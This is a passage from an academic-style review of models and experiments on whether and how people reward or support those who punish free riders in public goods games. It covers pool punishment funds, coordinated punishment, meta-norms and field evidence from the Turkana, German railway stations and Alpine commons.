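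dos Santos and Peña (2017), in *Antisocial rewarding in structured populations*, analyse a version in which a fund pays out only if at least two people in the group support it. In a large, randomly mixed population, rewarding contributors can then be stable, but it can never start from rarity. If a payment of 1 brings each supporter of a fund 2, and the public good is the same as before, their equation puts the tipping point at about 80 percent.

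Studies disagree to some extent about whether local interaction would solve this. Szolnoki and Perc (2015) simulated the game on a grid in *Antisocial pool rewarding does not deter public cooperation*. They found that defectors' reward funds did not prevent cooperation as long as cooperators could also reward each other. Clusters of defectors eventually failed because they produced no public good. dos Santos and Peña studied a wider range of population structures, with weaker selection, and found that local interaction sometimes made things worse. Larger rewards helped prosocial rewarding persist once it was common, but made it harder for it to invade. Sasaki and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a single fund that defectors cannot use. This assumption seems reasonable if the outside source checks who contributed before it adds any money.

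### Who sets the bonus for punishers

Sasaki and colleagues make an important advance by showing that willingness to pay into the fund can evolve, but their model assumes the rule for dividing it. Punishers spread because this rule counts them twice. Rewarders might prefer a fund that gave everyone an equal share, since the extra share for punishers leaves less for them, but the model has no strategy for supporting such a fund. Anyone who pays for rewards also pays extra to punishers, just as everyone who follows the norm in the model of Kendal and colleagues also rewards punishers.

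Nguyen and colleagues also found that the choice of recipient matters. They simulated 10,000 players on a grid, with an outside institution that could pay ordinary cooperators, peer punishers, people who reward cooperation, or any combination of these. Paying ordinary cooperators produced no more cooperation than paying nobody. Cooperation was highest when the institution paid punishers, whether or not it also paid others, although this made a clear difference only when peer incentives had a strong effect on their targets. Defectors survived in every case. The simulation supports favouring enforcers, but it does not test the fund itself, because the punishers were peer punishers and the institution never ran out of money.

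### Who knows who paid

The final state depends on an authority that knows what each person has paid and can fine them accordingly. Sasaki and colleagues assume that this authority has sole control of rewards and fines once it exists. It can therefore prevent people from punishing irresponsibly, and no third-order free riders can arise.

The authority has to track payments to the punishment fund and to the public good separately. None of the five strategies pays for punishment while defecting in the public goods game. Someone who did this among four punishers would earn 2.3 if paying 0.1 into the punishment fund protected them from fines, while punishers would earn only 1.9. If the fund still fined them as a defector, they would earn 1.66 and could not invade. Universal punishment is therefore safe from such people only if those who pay into the fund can still be fined for defecting.

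A deeper problem is explaining where the rule against second-order free riding comes from. Before anyone has heard of a punishment fund, people have no reason to think that failing to support one is wrong. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this open, and in their 2014 essay they call the reasoning circular, because people are supposed to join the system based on a moral judgement that only the system provides.

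The essay suggests that the rule could have formed after an early punisher singled out an outsider who had broken no rule and could not retaliate. People who believe that wrongdoers get punished often assume the reverse, that anyone who gets punished must have done wrong. Onlookers might therefore have concluded that the victim was guilty of something, such as failing to contribute, and begun to treat that as an offence. Sasaki and colleagues present this as a conjecture, without a model or an experiment to test it.

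## Which arrangements can start from a few individuals?

A behaviour can spread from rarity in at least four ways, and arguments about rewarding punishers often run them together:

- A single newcomer earns more than the population average. This is invasion when rare in the strict sense.
- A small cluster earns more than the average, although a lone member would not.
- Chance carries the behaviour past a tipping point, and selection does the rest.
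- Another behaviour spreads first and changes the population so that the new one pays.

The first two can be far apart, as in the five-player game from the start. A lone punisher among defectors ends with −1.6, while punishers in a group of five earn 2 each. If each of a rare punisher's co-players is also a punisher with probability $a$, the punisher's expected payoff is $3.6a-1.6$. For this to be positive, punishers would have to fill more than 44 percent of the places in one another's groups, which is a high share for people who aren't close relatives.

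| Arrangement | Does a lone newcomer among defectors gain? | Route from rarity |
|---|---|---|
| Peers reward punishers (Kendal and colleagues) | No | Chance |
| Linked incentives at two levels (Okada and colleagues) | No | None in the model, whose infinite population leaves no room for chance |
| Reward fund: people who pay into it (Sasaki and colleagues) | Yes, with enough outside money | Their own payoff |
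| Reward fund: punishers (Sasaki and colleagues) | No | Rewarders spread first |

In several other models, punishment can start from a few individuals, or seems to, without any reward for punishers. These models test whether such rewards are necessary.

### Punishing only when enough others will

Boyd et al. model groups of 18 people who interact for 25 periods on average. In the first period, members can pay to signal that they are willing to punish. Everyone then decides whether to contribute, at a cost of $c$, to produce a benefit of $b$ that the whole group shares. If at least a set number of other members also signalled, punishers contribute and punish those who did not contribute. Otherwise they defect and do not punish. Non-punishers defect until someone punishes them, then contribute.

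Punishing also gets cheaper in company. When $m$ people punish one free rider, each of them pays

$$\frac{k}{m^2}$$

in the main case. A lone punisher would pay $k$, whereas four punishers pay a sixteenth of $k$ each and a quarter of $k$ between them. Boyd et al. justify this by noting that a heavily outnumbered target is unlikely to hurt anyone by fighting back.

Suppose that $b=4c$, that the signalling cost and $k$ are both $1.5c$, and that punishers act only if three others signal. A punisher who finds too few allies loses only $1.5c$. With exactly four punishers in the group, each ends up about $54c$ ahead, because nearly everyone contributes from the second period onwards. Signalling is therefore worthwhile if the chance of finding three allies is above about 2.7 percent.

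In randomly formed groups, the chance of finding at least three allies is only about 0.06 percent when punishers make up 1 percent of the population, so they die out. Boyd et al. then assume a relatedness of 0.07 within groups, a rough estimate for human foragers. If this gives each of a punisher's 17 companions a 7 percent chance of being a punisher, the chance of finding at least three allies rises to 11 percent, and rare punishers spread. The chance of finding at least four is about 2.7 percent, roughly the break-even point. This rough calculation fits Boyd et al.'s finding that punishers who need one, two or three allies can invade and those who need more cannot. When $b$ is only $2c$, none of them can invade.

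This arrangement can start from a few individuals if they are clustered, and in the five-player game it needs far less clustering than unconditional punishment does. It also works in groups of 72, and with lower relatedness if cooperation is more valuable.

Second-order free riders do not undo the result. Punishers outearn non-punishers only in groups that contain exactly enough punishers, where cooperation would end if one of them stopped. Their reward, in effect, is the share of the public good that would disappear without them. In groups with more than enough punishers, each would do better to leave the punishing to the others. The population therefore settles into a mixture of punishers and non-punishers. Boyd et al. also add people who never punish but contribute as soon as enough others signal. These people replace the non-punishers, while the share of punishers stays about the same.

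Someone might signal and then fail to punish, so signaling must lower the signaler's payoff enough to make bluffing unprofitable. A more serious gap is that the model doesn't let free riders gang up on contributors. If they could, a few prosocial punishers would again be outnumbered and could not get started by coordinating.

### Leaving the game

In the model of Hauert and colleagues, which has no relatives, signals or rewards, people can stay out of the public goods game and take a safe income of 1, as when someone gathers mushrooms instead of joining a hunt. With this option, punishers prevail 72 percent of the time, which follows from the chances of one newcomer taking over a population of 100.

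| Everyone else | Newcomer | Chance of taking over |
|---|---|---|
| Defectors | Non-participant | 25% |
| Non-participants | Contributor who does not punish | 7% |
| Non-participants | Punisher | 7% |
| Contributors who do not punish | Defector | 8% |
| Punishers | Contributor who does not punish | 1% |

Punishers have no initial advantage over other contributors. Either type can take over a population of non-participants, but a single contributor earns the same safe income as everyone else, because a game needs more than one willing player. A second contributor has to arise by chance. If the two then meet in a game without defectors, each earns 2, and selection favours contributors from then on.

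Once contributors who do not punish have taken over, defectors soon replace them, and the cycle begins again. Punishers dominate because they are replaced more slowly. Only contributors who do not punish can replace them, and only by drift, which succeeds 1 time in 100.

This route combines two of the four meanings. Non-participants replace the defectors, and a second punisher appears by chance. The route can work in populations larger than 100, since Hauert and colleagues find the same pattern with 1,000 people when random changes of strategy are rare. But the population must become nearly uniform between such changes. That does not happen in the infinite population of Sasaki and colleagues, where rare punishers need the reward fund even if people can stay out. Hauert and colleagues describe the infinite version of their own game as inconclusive.

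For punishers to spread from a few individuals, people must be free to stay out without being fined. When punishers also fine non-participants, a punisher's chance of taking over a population of non-participants falls from 7 percent to 0.5 percent, and punishers prevail only 40 percent of the time. Nobody can opt out of some public goods, such as a stable climate.

### A punishment fund that gives refunds

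In *The evolution of punishing institutions*, Salahshour (2020) argues that punishment can evolve without relatedness, reputation or an option to leave. In this model, groups of nine play a public goods game, and contributors can also pay 1 into a punishment fund. The fund spends part of its money on fining defectors and the rest on fining contributors who did not pay into it. Defectors can set up their own fund, which fines contributors and any defectors who did not pay into it.

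In a population of 10,000, contributors who punish took over when both the public good and the punishment fund gave high returns. When the public good gave low returns but punishment was effective, defectors who punish took over instead. Punishment failed to evolve if the fund spent too little of its money, or almost all of it, on fining people who had not paid into it.

All four strategies began equally common, so these results do not show that punishment can spread when it starts out rare. Salahshour reports that a population of defectors who do not punish is stable whenever the public good's multiplier is below the group size. With a multiplier of 4, the first contributor who punishes gives up 2 in total and gets back 0.44, for a net payoff of −1.56, while the defectors get about 0. When the strategies start equally common, punishment can still win without a reward for punishers, which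 ordinary peer punishment does not achieve against second-order free riders.

A variant of the model does reward punishers, though not for particular acts of punishment. If a group has no one whom part of the fund is meant for, that part goes back to the people who financed it. Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, finds that this refund helps punishing institutions evolve.

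The payoff equations in the 2020 version suggest that returning unspent money can even change whether punishers can invade when rare. Suppose the fund multiplies payments by 5 and sets half aside for fining contributors who did not pay into it. The first contributor who punishes is surrounded by defectors, so there are no such contributors to fine and the fund returns the unused 2.5. With this refund, the punisher ends with 0.94 instead of −1.56 and can invade.

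The 2.5 refund depends on someone adding money. A payment of 1 into a punishment fund can plausibly do 5 worth of damage to a free rider, but it cannot become 5 worth of money unless someone adds the difference. The refund therefore works much like the subsidy that gets rewarders started in the model of Sasaki and colleagues. It also helps defectors who punish. The first one finds no contributors to fine, gets back the same 2.5 after paying only 1, and ends with 1.5. Setting aside 60 percent for people who did not pay would put the contributor ahead, with 1.44 to the defector's 1.

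### Rewarders who make room for punishers

People who reward cooperation can also make it possible for punishers to spread, even if they don't reward the punishers themselves. In *Carrot or Stick?*, Herold (2003) models a large population divided into separate groups, whose members interact in pairs. One person decides whether to help, and the other can then give up some of their own payoff to reward help or punish a refusal. Potential helpers don't know whether their partner rewards or punishes, but they know how many people in their group do, and they help only if there are enough of them.

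In the main example, each group has 20 potential recipients. Helping costs 1 and is worth 5 to the recipient. Rewarding or punishing costs the recipient 1 and raises or lowers the helper's payoff by 2. Helping then gives a higher payoff than refusing if at least 11 of the 20 recipients reward help or punish refusals.

Rewarders have an advantage over punishers when they are rare. In a group with too few rewarders, nobody helps, so the rewarders have nothing to reward and lose nothing. In a group that happens to have 11 rewarders, everyone helps and each rewarder nets 4. Rare punishers, however, meet refusals from nearly everyone, and punishing each one reduces their own payoff.

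Rewarders spread until they make up about 59 percent of recipients. They stop there because groups increasingly contain more rewarders than they need, and selfish recipients in those groups get help without having to reward it. Without rewarders, punishers would have to exceed about 44 percent of recipients before punishing became advantageous. But rewards and punishments influence helpers equally in this example, so the rewarders already meet that threshold and punishers can invade. Punishers then replace both selfish recipients and rewarders, because a punisher whom everyone helps has no one to punish and so bears no cost. Herold calls the rewarders a "catalyst". If a reward cost 3 instead of 1, however, rewarders would stop at about 35 percent under the same equations, too few to let punishers invade.

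Herold's model follows the same order as the reward fund, with rewarders first, punishers second and no rewards at the end. The fund attracts punishers by giving them a double share, but in Herold's model nobody rewards punishers. Rewarders help them only by making people behave well, which leaves less to punish. The model has no meta-norm, and it needs no outside money because the gains from cooperation cover the rewards. It is probably the clearest case against the view that punishers need a reward of their own, although someone must still reward cooperation.

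Invasion by rare rewarders also depends heavily on small groups. When 1 percent of recipients are rewarders, a group of 20 recipients will almost never contain the 11 rewarders needed, and a rewarder's average advantage is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. That technically counts as invasion when rare, but drift would swamp it in any real population. With three recipients per group, two rewarders are enough and the advantage is about 0.08.

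An option to stay out helps punishers in the model of Hauert and colleagues but works against them in Herold's. The threat of punishment can make helping better than refusing, but not better than avoiding the interaction. Herold finds that if potential helpers can stay out, a population of punishers is no longer stable, and people who both punish and reward can spread in it.

### Returns that rise with the number of contributors

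Recent models change the public good instead of the incentives. In *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment*, Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2025) let the multiplier rise with the share of contributors, either in the whole population or in each group. This reasonably describes projects with economies of scale.

In the five-player game with a fine of 0.5, at least 20 percent of contributors must be punishers to keep defectors out when the multiplier is 3. If the multiplier instead rises with the share of contributors, reaching 3.5 when everyone contributes, the minimum depends on whether that share is measured in the whole population or in the group. It drops to 15 percent if the share is measured in the population, the same as with a constant multiplier of 3.5. It drops to 11 percent if the share is measured in the group, because a defector then also lowers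 the return on the other members' contributions, part of which goes to the defector. If the multiplier rises by more than about 1.1 within the group, universal contribution is stable without any punishers.

This only partly eases the second-order problem. Whenever defectors appear, selection still favours contributors who do not punish, but the population can tolerate more of them. The arrangement also does not help punishment start. Wang and colleagues find that universal defection stays stable in every version, and in the example a lone punisher ends with a payoff of −1.58 instead of −1.6.

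Wang and colleagues (2026) study finite populations in which payoffs only slightly influence whom people copy. Each strategy's long-run frequency then depends on the multiplier in groups where everyone punishes and in groups where everyone contributes without punishing, but not on the multiplier in mixed groups. If the multiplier is the same in those two kinds of group, punishers are more common than contributors who do not punish, provided that a fine takes more from the person fined than it costs the punisher.

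That apparent solution to the second-order problem depends on weak selection, meaning that payoffs hardly affect which types spread. The 2026 formula makes punishers the most common of the three types when it is given the group size, multiplier, fine and punishing cost used by Hauert and colleagues, and a population of 100 in which everyone must play. Hauert and colleagues found almost nothing but defectors in the same game, because payoffs had more influence in their simulations. Under weak selection, a punisher who is losing money can still take over nearly as often as it would by chance alone, and each type's share stays close to one third.

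## Do people reward those who punish?

Models of peer reward predict what would happen if people rewarded punishers, but the evidence on whether people actually do so conflicts. In some experiments observers give punishers money or help, while in others they treat punishers no better than anyone else.

A fair test has to compare punishers with people who did not punish. If 70 percent of observers would help a punisher and 70 percent would also help someone who let a free rider off, the help gives people no extra reason to punish. In the earlier two-trait example, punishers gained more than they lost when $p > k/r$, where $k$ is the cost of punishing, $r$ is the reward and $p$ is the share of people who give it. That example assumed that nobody gives the same reward to a non-punisher. With real people, $p$ has to be the amount by which punishing raises someone's chance of a reward.

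### Punishers with a stake in the game

Kiyonari and Barclay's *Cooperation in social dilemmas* provides the strongest laboratory evidence that people do not reward punishers. In three experiments, participants played a cooperative game in which they could punish and reward each other, and could respond to how others had used these sanctions. They supported people who had rewarded cooperators, by rewarding them or by punishing those who had given no rewards. But they did not reward people who had punished free riders, or punish those who had failed to do so.

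Participants did not approve of punishers more than non-punishers, even when non-punishers were clearly unwilling to use sanctions to support cooperation. So the result doesn't seem to be due to participants assuming that non-punishers preferred to encourage cooperation in other ways.

An earlier talk by Kiyonari, *Punishing non-cooperators doesn't yield a solution to the problem of cooperation*, adds that second-order rewards were common enough to cover what people had spent on rewarding cooperators. The meta-incentive game of Okada and colleagues requires slightly more, because people who give second-order rewards have to pay for those too. If each incentive costs half as much as the one below it, second-order rewards cover the cost of rewarding a helper once an incentive is worth twice its cost, but cooperation is stable only when an incentive is worth more than three times its cost, the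 ratio given earlier.

Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Third-party punishers are rewarded, but third-party helpers even more so*, got a result more favourable to punishers. In their game, one player decides how to divide money with another, a third party can respond, and a bystander can then reward the third party. Bystanders rewarded third parties who punished selfish players, but gave more to those who helped the victims.

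The two results may differ because Kiyonari and Barclay's punishers were players in the game, while Raihani and Bshary's were outsiders. *The Evaluation of Second- and Third-Party Punishers*, which reports two studies with 234 undergraduates in total, compared these situations directly. In the first study, participants rated punishers favourably in a third-party game but not in a public goods game. This is the same pattern as the two earlier results, although the study measured opinions rather than payments.

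A likely reason is that a punisher in a public goods game is also one of the free rider's victims. In the five-player game, each person who doesn't contribute costs every other member 0.6, so a fine can look like revenge. Spending 0.3 to take 0.5 from a free rider also leaves the punisher 0.2 better off relative to that person, which could look like an attempt to get ahead. Observers have less reason to suspect either motive in an outsider who has lost nothing. Barclay's participants did come to trust a fellow player who punished, but only when the free rider was persistent.

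This is a problem for peer reward in public goods games, where the people best placed to punish are usually members of the group. The meta-incentive game is closer to Raihani and Bshary's design, because its observer fines a free rider for how they treated someone else.

### Observers prefer people who compensate victims

Dhaliwal, Patil and Cushman (2021), in *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation*, examined the preference for helpers in 24 studies with 21,296 participants. Most used a hypothetical game in which two people start with 100 cents each and the first can take 50 from the second. A third person then receives 10 cents and can spend it either to take 50 from the thief or to give 50 to the victim.

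In one study, 1,002 participants read about a third person who had either punished a thief or compensated the victim, and rated that person's trustworthiness and morality on a seven-point scale. They rated compensators higher. Even participants who said they would have punished the thief themselves did so. The result held in a replication with 981 people. In a further study, participants also considered compensators more generous, although both choices cost 10 cents.

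Punishers still scored above the midpoint of the scale, so participants did not dislike them. But these ratings compare punishers with compensators, not with people who did nothing, so they cannot show whether punishing improved anyone's reputation.

By preferring compensation to punishment, observers favour the response that leaves theft profitable. A thief keeps the stolen 50 cents if someone compensates the victim, but gains nothing if punished. Compensation also leaves more money in the game (250 cents between thief and victim instead of 150), which may be part of its appeal. When people can help victims instead of punishing, as in the signalling experiments of Jordan and colleagues, praise and trust may draw them away from punishment.

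### People who depend on each other

In most of these experiments, observers had little to lose by ignoring a punisher. Horne varied how much group members needed each other in several experiments, including those in *Collective Benefits, Exchange Interests, and Norm Enforcement* (2004) and *Explaining Norm Enforcement* (2007).

In these experiments, a computer-simulated thief stole points from group members, and each victim decided whether to punish the thief. Members also exchanged points with one another, so they could show approval or disapproval of a victim by giving more or fewer points. Horne measured the meta-norm as the difference between what people gave to victims who punished and to victims who did not. Both kinds of victim had been robbed, so sympathy alone cannot explain a difference.

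To see how dependence could matter, suppose two members give each other one point. Neither gains if a received point is worth the same as a kept one, but if it is worth three times as much, as in one of Horne's related experiments, each gives up 1 and receives 3, a net gain of 2. Someone who fails to support a regular partner risks losing that gain in every later exchange. Supporting a punisher can then be in a person's own interest, which avoids the usual problem of explaining why anyone would make a sacrifice to reward punishers.

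People gave punishers more support when they depended on each other more, and groups with stronger support punished more often. Horne concludes that people enforced this meta-norm of supporting punishers because they cared about their relationships, rather than because of the costs and benefits of the punishment. In her 2004 study, she also found that enforcement was stronger when punishing wrongdoers left group members with more to exchange.

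Highly dependent members rewarded punishers even when the punishment left the group worse off overall. These peer rewards could therefore sustain a wasteful norm, much as the threat of losing mutual aid could in Panchanathan and Boyd's model.

Horne and Cutlip (2002) predicted that raising the cost of punishing would discourage punishment directly but also strengthen the meta-norm that encourages it, and their experiments mostly supported both predictions. The second effect fits Okada and colleagues' assumption that the reward for punishing is proportional to what the punisher spent. A model with a fixed reward would underestimate the support for people who punish when the cost is high.

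It is less clear how far these results extend beyond small groups. In a review of Horne's later book on the subject, Deflem (2009) accepts that they apply to interactions between individuals but doubts that they can readily explain the behaviour of larger groups and institutions.

### Strangers at railway stations

If dependence is what makes people support punishers, punishers should get little support from strangers. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2014) tested this in *Direct and indirect punishment among strangers in the field* by staging incidents in front of people who did not know they were in an experiment. According to NYU Abu Dhabi's *The Unexpected Outcomes of Direct and Indirect Punishment*, an actor threw a paper coffee cup onto the platform at the two busiest stations in Cologne. A second actor reprimanded the first, then dropped a bag of books in front of an observer.

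Observers helped these punishers no more often than they helped an actor who had neither littered nor reprimanded anyone. They helped litterers much less often. In another part of the experiment, Balafoutas and colleagues found that observers punished litterers directly, by confronting them, less often when they could withhold help instead.

These results favour Panchanathan and Boyd's account, in which people punish free riders by refusing to help them, over any account in which onlookers reward those who speak up. Refusing help also carries little risk of retaliation. But the platform was an unlikely place to find rewards, because observers had no reason to expect to meet the punisher again.

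A later experiment in Germany found that punishers did receive more help. Choi, Poertner and Sambanis (2019), in *Parochialism, social norms, and discrimination against immigrants*, staged 1,614 incidents in front of 7,142 bystanders at 29 stations. A man dropped a coffee cup, and a woman asked him to pick it up, which he did unwillingly. A woman then took a phone call and dropped a bag of oranges. In about half of the trials she was the woman who had confronted the man, and in the rest she was a different woman.

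| Woman who dropped the oranges | Had confronted the litterer | Someone else had confronted him |
|---|---|---|
| German | 83.9% | 73.3% |
| Immigrant wearing a hijab | 72.9% | 60.4% |

The percentages show how often at least one bystander helped. The difference for women wearing a hijab is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.006$), while the difference for German women falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance ($p = 0.053$). The assistants who recorded whether bystanders helped knew which version they were staging, so their expectations could have influenced the results.

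The two experiments may not contradict each other, because they used different comparisons. In Cologne, the researchers compared punishers with someone who had no violation to respond to. Choi and colleagues compared them with a woman at a scene where someone else had confronted the litterer. Bystanders may have seen her as leaving the punishment to others. If so, people might treat punishers like anyone else but give slightly less help to second-order free riders. More simply, the confrontation may have made the punisher more noticeable. The number of onlookers may also matter, since on average more than four people could help in each of the later trials.

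Even if the whole difference was a response to punishing, the incentive to punish is weak. Confronting the litterer raised a German woman's chance of receiving help by about 11 percentage points. In the two-trait example, $p$ would be about 0.11, so confronting someone is worthwhile only if the benefit of the help is more than nine times the harm from the confrontation. For the women wearing a hijab, the ratio is about eight. Most people who confront a litterer also don't need a stranger's help a minute later.

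### Blaming people who fail to punish

A community can encourage punishment by treating non-punishers worse, even if it never treats punishers better than ordinary members. Axelrod proposed this meta-norm, and recent evidence for it is stronger than Kiyonari and Barclay's results suggest.

In *Collective Sanction Enforcement*, Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025) had pairs play a prisoner's dilemma in front of one or more third parties, who could pay to punish the players. In some versions, third parties could also pay to punish each other for how they had responded. The game was anonymous and took place only once, so nobody could build a reputation or expect anything in return. The researchers ran it in the United Kingdom and India.

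British third parties punished defectors less often and less heavily when other third parties were present, consistent with leaving some of the cost to others. When third parties could also punish each other, they strongly punished peers who let defectors off or who punished cooperators, and punishment of defectors increased. With these fines, a player whose partner cooperated did better by cooperating too.

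In India, third parties also punished peers who had not fined defectors, but they were less consistent about punishing those who had fined cooperators. They fined players less overall, and defecting remained more profitable than cooperating. Kamei and colleagues suggest that norms about punishing strangers may be weaker in societies with traditionally tight kinship, but they lack direct evidence for this.

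Kamei and colleagues note that a community could use rewards instead of these second-order fines, but caution that peer rewards tend to have weaker effects than peer punishments. Their experiment provides evidence only for the fines.

Mathew's *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society* is a field study of the Turkana, a pastoral population of about a million people in northern Kenya. The Turkana have no central authority to organise warfare. A few hundred men at a time raid neighbouring groups for cattle, each with about a 1 in 100 chance of being killed. Men fine or beat others of about their own age who desert or act as cowards.

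Mathew asked Turkana adults to judge fictional warriors who had seen someone act like a coward. The seven questions included whether the warrior had done wrong, whether he deserved criticism or punishment, and whether the participant would refuse to help him or to let him marry into the family. Seventy people compared a warrior who punished the coward appropriately with one who did nothing. Another 60 judged warriors who punished too severely or punished an innocent man.

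Participants disapproved far more of the warrior who did nothing. Mathew's test results imply a gap of at least 56 percentage points between the shares of disapproving answers about him and about the man who punished appropriately. In a similar study of adultery with 59 people, the gap was at least 71 points. (The tests count each person's seven answers as though different people had given them, so they overstate the precision of the results. The gaps are too large for this to change the conclusion.)

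Participants disapproved more of excessive punishment than of not punishing at all, and most of all of punishing an innocent man. They were also more likely to consider a punishment wrong if the punisher acted alone without consulting others, or did not belong to the group recognised as responsible for punishing. That group is the man's age mates for cowardice and the wronged husband's clan for adultery.

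Kiyonari and Barclay's participants had no such recognised duty to punish, which may explain why they did not blame non-punishers. In the experiment by Kamei and colleagues, the third parties' only role was to respond to others' behaviour, and among the Turkana, custom determines who should act. In both cases, an observer can tell whether someone has failed to do what the group expected.

However, these opinions are not the same as rewards or fines. Mathew reports no case in which the Turkana directly punished someone for failing to punish. She suggests that such failures may be rare or hard to detect, or that milder consequences are enough, since obeying a norm about punishing is usually less of a burden than going on a raid. Her results show that people who punish appropriately avoid disapproval, which may be the only benefit they receive for punishing.

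### Appointed guards in the Italian Alps

Some communities appointed people to enforce their rules instead of leaving enforcement to whoever saw a violation. Casari examined about 200 communities in the Italian Alps that managed common pastures and forests between the thirteenth and nineteenth centuries (*Emergence of Endogenous Legal Institutions*, 2007). Over time, these communities replaced informal arrangements with written charters.

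A working paper with the same main title, *Emergence of Endogenous Legal Institutions* (2000), describes how the rules limited how much people could take and when they could use the land. According to *Managing the commons at ESNIE*, most charters also marked the boundaries of the common land and set out how to appoint supervisors. Some communities hired guards to keep outsiders away.

Villagers who shared pastures for generations must have depended heavily on each other. Horne's experiments suggest they would strongly support informal enforcers, but they still chose formal rules. Mutual dependence may have supported enforcement without making it reliable enough, perhaps because newcomers and trespassers had less to lose from a villager's disapproval.

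A guard's pay rewards enforcement, but which model it fits depends on who funds it. If all villagers pay a levy, the arrangement resembles pool punishment, and the community needs a way to deal with people who refuse to pay. If guards keep part of the fines, violators pay for enforcement and other villagers do not have to contribute.

Keeping the fines could make a large difference to the first punisher. In the five-player game, a lone punisher who kept the fines of 0.5 from four defectors would collect 2 and end with 0.4 instead of −1.6. Punishers could then invade a population of defectors without outside money or rewards from anyone else. But one person may be unable to make violators pay without the community's support. The income would also disappear once everyone followed the rules, and punishers would profit from fining people whether or not they had broken the rules.

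The charters are better evidence for how groups maintain enforcement than for how it begins, because a village that can agree on a charter and appoint supervisors can already make collective decisions. Sasaki and colleagues' model also assumes an authority, but its reward fund depends on outside money, whereas rewards paid from a levy or a share of fines would not.

Formal enforcement may also weaken informal support for punishers. Mathew suggests that useful meta-norms could decay where a central authority takes over punishment, which might explain why participants in laboratory studies often punish the wrong people. Horne similarly speculates, according to Deflem's account of her book, that strong legal systems make people less dependent on each other and so weaken informal control. Kamei and colleagues found some evidence against this, since their British participants live under a strong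 legal system but still punished third parties who failed to punish.

### What the results mean for the models

The studies used different kinds of observers and benefits, which accounts for much of the disagreement.

| Study | Observer's relationship to the punisher | Possible benefit | Result for punishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperation in social dilemmas* | Player in the same game | Rewards and approval | No better than non-punishers |
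| Raihani and Bshary | Bystander judging an outsider's response | Money | Rewarded, but less than helpers |
| Horne | Exchange partner | More points in later exchanges | Better, especially when partners depend on each other |
| Balafoutas and colleagues | Stranger | Help with dropped books | No better than people with nothing to punish |
| Choi and colleagues | Stranger | Help with dropped oranges | Better than people who did not confront the litterer |
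| Mathew | Member of the same society | Avoiding disapproval | Better if the punishment is fair and has group support |

Kendal and colleagues assume that everyone who follows a norm rewards those who enforce it. None of these studies supports such a broad assumption. If only half of the people who follow the norm rewarded punishers in the two-trait example, punishing would never be worthwhile, even if everyone followed the norm. The assumption is more plausible in a small group whose members need each other, where Horne found the strongest support for punishers. Chance is also most likely to carry the norm past its tipping points in small groups.

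The Turkana evidence raises a more specific problem for the first punishers. In the example, where 90 percent of people follow the norm, a lone punisher gains 0.8 on average from each punishment. But suppose people disapprove of anyone who punishes alone, so that their response lowers a lone punisher's payoff by 2 each time instead of raising it by 2. The punisher then loses 2.8 on average. Peer reward could still help punishers who first win the support of others, which fits the coordinated punishment that Boyd et al. modelled. In their model, acting together reduces what punishers lose by punishing, whereas for the Turkana it also makes the punishment legitimate.

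The evidence also gives more reason to doubt that the same people give every kind of incentive, as they do in the model of Okada and colleagues. *Within-Individual Associations among Third-Party Intervention Strategies* reports that people who help victims tend to reward generosity, but people who punish selfishness do not. Rewarding at one level may also be linked to rewarding at the next, since Kiyonari and Barclay's participants rewarded those who rewarded others.

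Neither link extends to punishers. Dhaliwal and colleagues found that even people who preferred to punish gave higher ratings to those who compensated victims, so it is risky to assume that punishers will reward other punishers. The findings fit better with a version of the meta-incentive game in which people reward helpers and those who reward helpers, but there are no punishers to reward. Cooperation can still be stable in that version.

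## Peer payment or a common fund: cost, stability and abuse

The choice between peer payment and a common fund depends on what each one costs, how long it lasts and how easily people can abuse it. Most studies have compared a punishment fund with ordinary peer punishment, in which nobody repays the punishers. They therefore test peer payment only indirectly, by showing how large a loss the payments would have to cover.

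### What a fund costs and what it secures

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) models a population in which peer punishers and pool punishers compete. Groups of five play a public goods game, and anyone can stay out for a safe income of 1. Contributing costs 1, and each contribution is tripled and shared among the other four members. For each defector in the group, a peer punisher pays 0.7 to take 0.7 from that defector. A pool punisher pays 0.7 into a fund before the game, and each payment into the fund takes 0.7 from every defector in the group.

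If everyone contributes, peer punishers earn 2 each and pool punishers 1.3, because the fund costs the same whether or not anyone defects. Paying into the fund costs less than peer punishment once a punisher meets more than one defector per game on average, which happens when defectors exceed 25 percent of the population.

In return, the fund can identify and fine second-order free riders even when nobody defects. A second-order free rider who plays with four pool punishers saves 0.7 by not paying into the fund but loses 2.8 in fines. If people always copy higher earners and very rarely switch strategy at random, the formulas of Sigmund and colleagues give the following long-run shares in a population of 100.

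| Types of punisher in the population | Second-order free riders go unpunished | Punishers also fine second-order free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Peer punishers only | 94% peer punishers | 94% peer punishers |
| Pool punishers only | 14% pool punishers | 100% pool punishers |
| Both | 95% peer punishers, 0.3% pool punishers | 100% pool punishers |

In the model of Sigmund and colleagues, as in that of Sasaki and colleagues, pool punishment does not last without second-order fines. These fines make almost no difference to peer punishers on their own. Sigmund and colleagues conclude that with a fund, "efficiency is traded for stability". Both kinds of punishment depend on people being able to stay out of the game.

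People who interact only with their neighbours may not need the option to stay out. Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, simulated pool punishment on a grid and tracked whether the fund stayed solvent, which requires payments to cover the cost of fining everyone who owes a fine. Punishers replaced second-order free riders when the fine for not paying into the fund exceeded the payment. With a payment of 1, a fine of 1.005 was enough but 0.995 was not. In some conditions the fund stayed solvent even though half the population defected, but it was never solvent where second-order free riders survived.

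That contrast partly reflects how Perc sets up the fines. Every second-order free rider pays the same fine regardless of how many punishers there are, so one of the two groups always earns more and drives the other out. The fund can also keep fining people while it is in debt. The simulation is therefore better evidence about maintaining a fund than about creating one.

A fund can also cost less than it does in these models, where each new pool punisher pays the full amount even if the fund already has enough. *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* examines a fund that needs a minimum number of payers and divides its running cost among everyone who pays. Suppose the fund in a large group needs payments of 1 from a fifth of the members. If everyone pays, each person owes only 0.2. If contributing to the public good costs 1, a fine above 0.2 then deters second-order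 free riders and a fine above 1.2 deters defectors. Without cost sharing, those fines would have to exceed 1 and 2.

However, sharing the cost does not help punishers spread when they are rare. If the fine for defectors is 1.5, punishers must make up over 40 percent of the population to earn more than defectors. Below 20 percent, the group cannot run the fund.

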